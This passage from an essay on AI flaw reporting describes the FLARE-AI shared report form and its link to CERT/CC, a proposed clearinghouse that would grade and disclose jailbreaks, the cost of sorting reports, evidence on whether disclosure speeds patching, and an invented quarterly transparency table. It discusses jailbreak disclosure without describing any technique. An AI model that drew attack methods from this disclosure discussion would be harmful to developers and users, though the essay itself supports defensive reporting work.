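FLARE-AI, the shared form, is an attempt to build part of this infrastructure. Reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations can mean spending a day or more filling in forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). FLARE-AI replaces those forms with one that has at most 30 fields, six of them required. It produces a file that other organizations' software can read, and it suggests who should receive the file.

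Longpre and colleagues describe a design in which the reporter can choose from dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and the system sends the report to each one chosen. When the site launched on July 1, 2026, however, it was only a demo. It produced the report and listed suitable recipients, but it delivered reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to take them. Zhu and colleagues were still building the other connections, and they don't appear to have announced since then that delivery to the large AI developers is fully working.

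The best-documented route leads to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the web platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. CERT/CC specialists review a report and contact the affected companies if they think it is warranted. They can also assign CVE numbers and publish a note. VINCE already handles reports for CISA, and the White House's new cybersecurity clearinghouse also uses it, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

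A researcher with a jailbreak that works on several models therefore has a plausible single place to send it. The nurse is less well served because, although FLARE-AI accepts her report, CERT/CC specializes in security, and its staff might not see a dosing error with no attacker as a case for coordination.

FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, and reporters can use it without identifying themselves. This protects them, but FLARE-AI alone can't show how many developers replied or how long they took. With the reporter's consent, it could log recipients and dates without describing the flaw. Until it does, CERT/CC and the other recipients have to track replies and response times.

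### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, go further than the other proposals on grading and published figures, but cover only jailbreaks. They want developers to make some changes immediately, including keeping reporting programs open all year. Non-disclosure agreements would still cover prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers.

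Later, an independent clearinghouse would take over much of the work. It would check the identity of anyone submitting a jailbreak, grade the jailbreak on a common scale with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Everyone would keep the finding confidential for a limited period while the developers fixed it. The clearinghouse would then help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from money contributed by the developers, and publicly report the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time to fix them for each model.

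Independent grading would remove the developer's temptation to mark its own failures as minor. The figures would also be the first to let readers compare developers on the same definitions, as long as the figures included unfixed jailbreaks.

Three details could cause disputes. Identity checks would keep dangerous material away from some malicious people, but they conflict with the anonymous reporting that Longpre and Appel recommend. A clearinghouse that depends on developers' money might hesitate to embarrass them, so the contributions would have to be fixed in advance and hard to withdraw. Developers also may not want governments to receive reports when they do. Anthropic lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks after officials learned of Amazon's finding, and it still argues that the finding was minor.

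OpenAI has preferred a different order for notifying people when its AI finds flaws in other people's software. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's five-stage plan, the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. This lets the people who have to write the fix control how far the news spreads. The approach suits a flaw in one program better than a jailbreak that works on six companies' models, where no single maintainer is in charge.

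### Cost, security and small developers

Making reports easier to send will produce more bad ones. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that projects like FLARE-AI have to manage a flood of reports, many of them not serious, and need credible organizations behind them. GitHub has already split its bounty into a public and a private program after receiving masses of AI-generated reports, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). At Apple, junk reports obscured a serious flaw in macOS, according to *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026).

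Copying every report to every developer would multiply this work, but sorting the reports first would reduce it. In the earlier invented example, sorting and reading 1,000 reports a month took one developer about 62 hours. If seven developers each received all 1,000, they would spend about 440 hours in total. If a coordinator did the sorting once and sent the nine serious reports to all seven, the total would be about 94 hours, including half an hour for each developer to read each report. The coordinator would need funding for its 62 hours, and any serious report it missed would not reach any developer. Reporters should therefore remain free to write to developers directly.

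A central store of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for attackers, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. FLARE-AI avoids most of the danger by not keeping reports. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose couldn't do this, because it would have to hold jailbreaks while grading them and might also host collections of them for training filters. It could reduce the damage from a break-in by deleting methods it no longer needs and keeping the dates and grades elsewhere. Developers already hold the same material, so a clearinghouse would add one target to several existing ones.

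Small developers may find it hard to connect their systems to machine-readable reports, and Longpre and colleagues worry that this could give larger companies an advantage. But a coordinator can email a small company, and a company that gets five reports a quarter can count them by hand. Heavier duties could apply only above a revenue threshold, as in Illinois. From January 1, 2028, the state's SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

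### Do deadlines and publicity speed up fixes?

All these proposals assume that developers will move faster if others are watching. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known study of this question, though it covers ordinary software. It used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to estimate how the chance of a patch changed once a flaw became public. At any given moment, a company that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one after disclosure as before it.

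If a company's daily chance of releasing a patch for each flaw rose from 1% to 2.5%, the time it took to patch half of its flaws would fall from about 69 days to about 27.

But nobody assigned flaws to be public or private at random, and the two kinds differ. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzed data the researchers had shared. In the raw figures for 2001 to 2003, publicly disclosed flaws waited longer for a patch than private ones. The blog suggests this is because people tend to report the most severe flaws privately and companies fix those first.

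After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blog concludes that patches for private reports took 35% longer on average, about 90% longer for minor flaws and 13% longer for severe ones. This appears to be a misreading of the blog's Cox model. The model estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so its positive average coefficient for private reports would mean that their patches came sooner. The model also fits the data poorly, and a later version changed the 35% to 63%. The reanalysis is a good reason to distrust simple comparisons of public and private reports, but it isn't a reliable second estimate of the effect.

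Publishing attack code is a more drastic step than announcing a flaw. Kenna Security (2020) and the Cyentia Institute analyzed 473 flaws that attackers had exploited and found that releasing attack code before a patch was available did not make companies treat the fix as more urgent. Kenna sells vulnerability management software to businesses that have to install patches, so it has some interest in the debate, but the result is a reason to be wary of using working jailbreaks to pressure developers.

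Evidence on deadlines is mostly favorable but less rigorous. Companies fix nearly all the bugs Project Zero reports before its deadline, but the team had no comparison group. NHTSA's late responses to petitions show that an agency can miss even a deadline set by law. The evidence on AI developers is limited to individual cases, such as OpenAI's reply the morning after an anonymous researcher went public.

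An audit could test whether a public deadline helps. The auditors would send developers comparable reports of minor flaws and, in a random half, announce the date on which they would publish. If developers fixed more of the flaws in that half, or fixed them sooner, the deadline would be the likely reason. It is reasonable to expect a public deadline to help, but nobody has measured by how much for AI.

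### A quarterly report

A developer could publish useful figures now, without waiting for a clearinghouse or a law. The summary should cover safety reports received two quarters earlier, so that even the latest have had 90 days to get an answer. A summary published in October would cover reports received from April to June and give the status of each 90 days after it arrived. The entries below are invented and concern reports about model behavior. Security reports need a separate column, because prompt answers to one kind of report could hide neglect of the other.

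| Line | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Reports received, by channel | 200: 120 by form, 60 by email, 20 through coordinators |
| Median time to substantive reply, counting unanswered reports | 24 days |
| Answered within 7, 30 and 90 days | 30%, 55% and 80% |
| Serious reports escalated | 18 of 20 |
| Valid reports mitigated within 90 days | 45 of 90 |
| Closures by reason | 30 fixed, 15 partly mitigated, 15 risk accepted, 40 rejected, 20 duplicates, 20 out of scope; 60 still open |
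| Verified closure rate | 22 of 200, or 11% |
| Fixes from the past year whose problem returned | 6 of 110 |
| Severity agreement, using first ratings | 48 of 80; the developer rated 25 lower and 7 higher than the reporter did |

This developer says it fixed 30 problems, but only 22 of the fixes passed a retest. The table also shows that the developer tends to rate reports as less serious than the people who sent them did. It does not describe how any jailbreak works.

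Thumbs-down clicks would far outnumber the other reports, so the developer should count them separately and explain how it picks out the serious ones. It should also state who did the retests and how many attempts they made. Someone outside the company could then repeat a random sample of the retests, as the FDA's effectiveness checks do for medical recalls. These repeats could use questions the developer hasn't seen, and Transluce already reserves the right to hold back some of its test prompts for this purpose. A small developer with few reports could publish only the number received, the number answered within 90 days, the number closed for each reason and the number of verified fixes.
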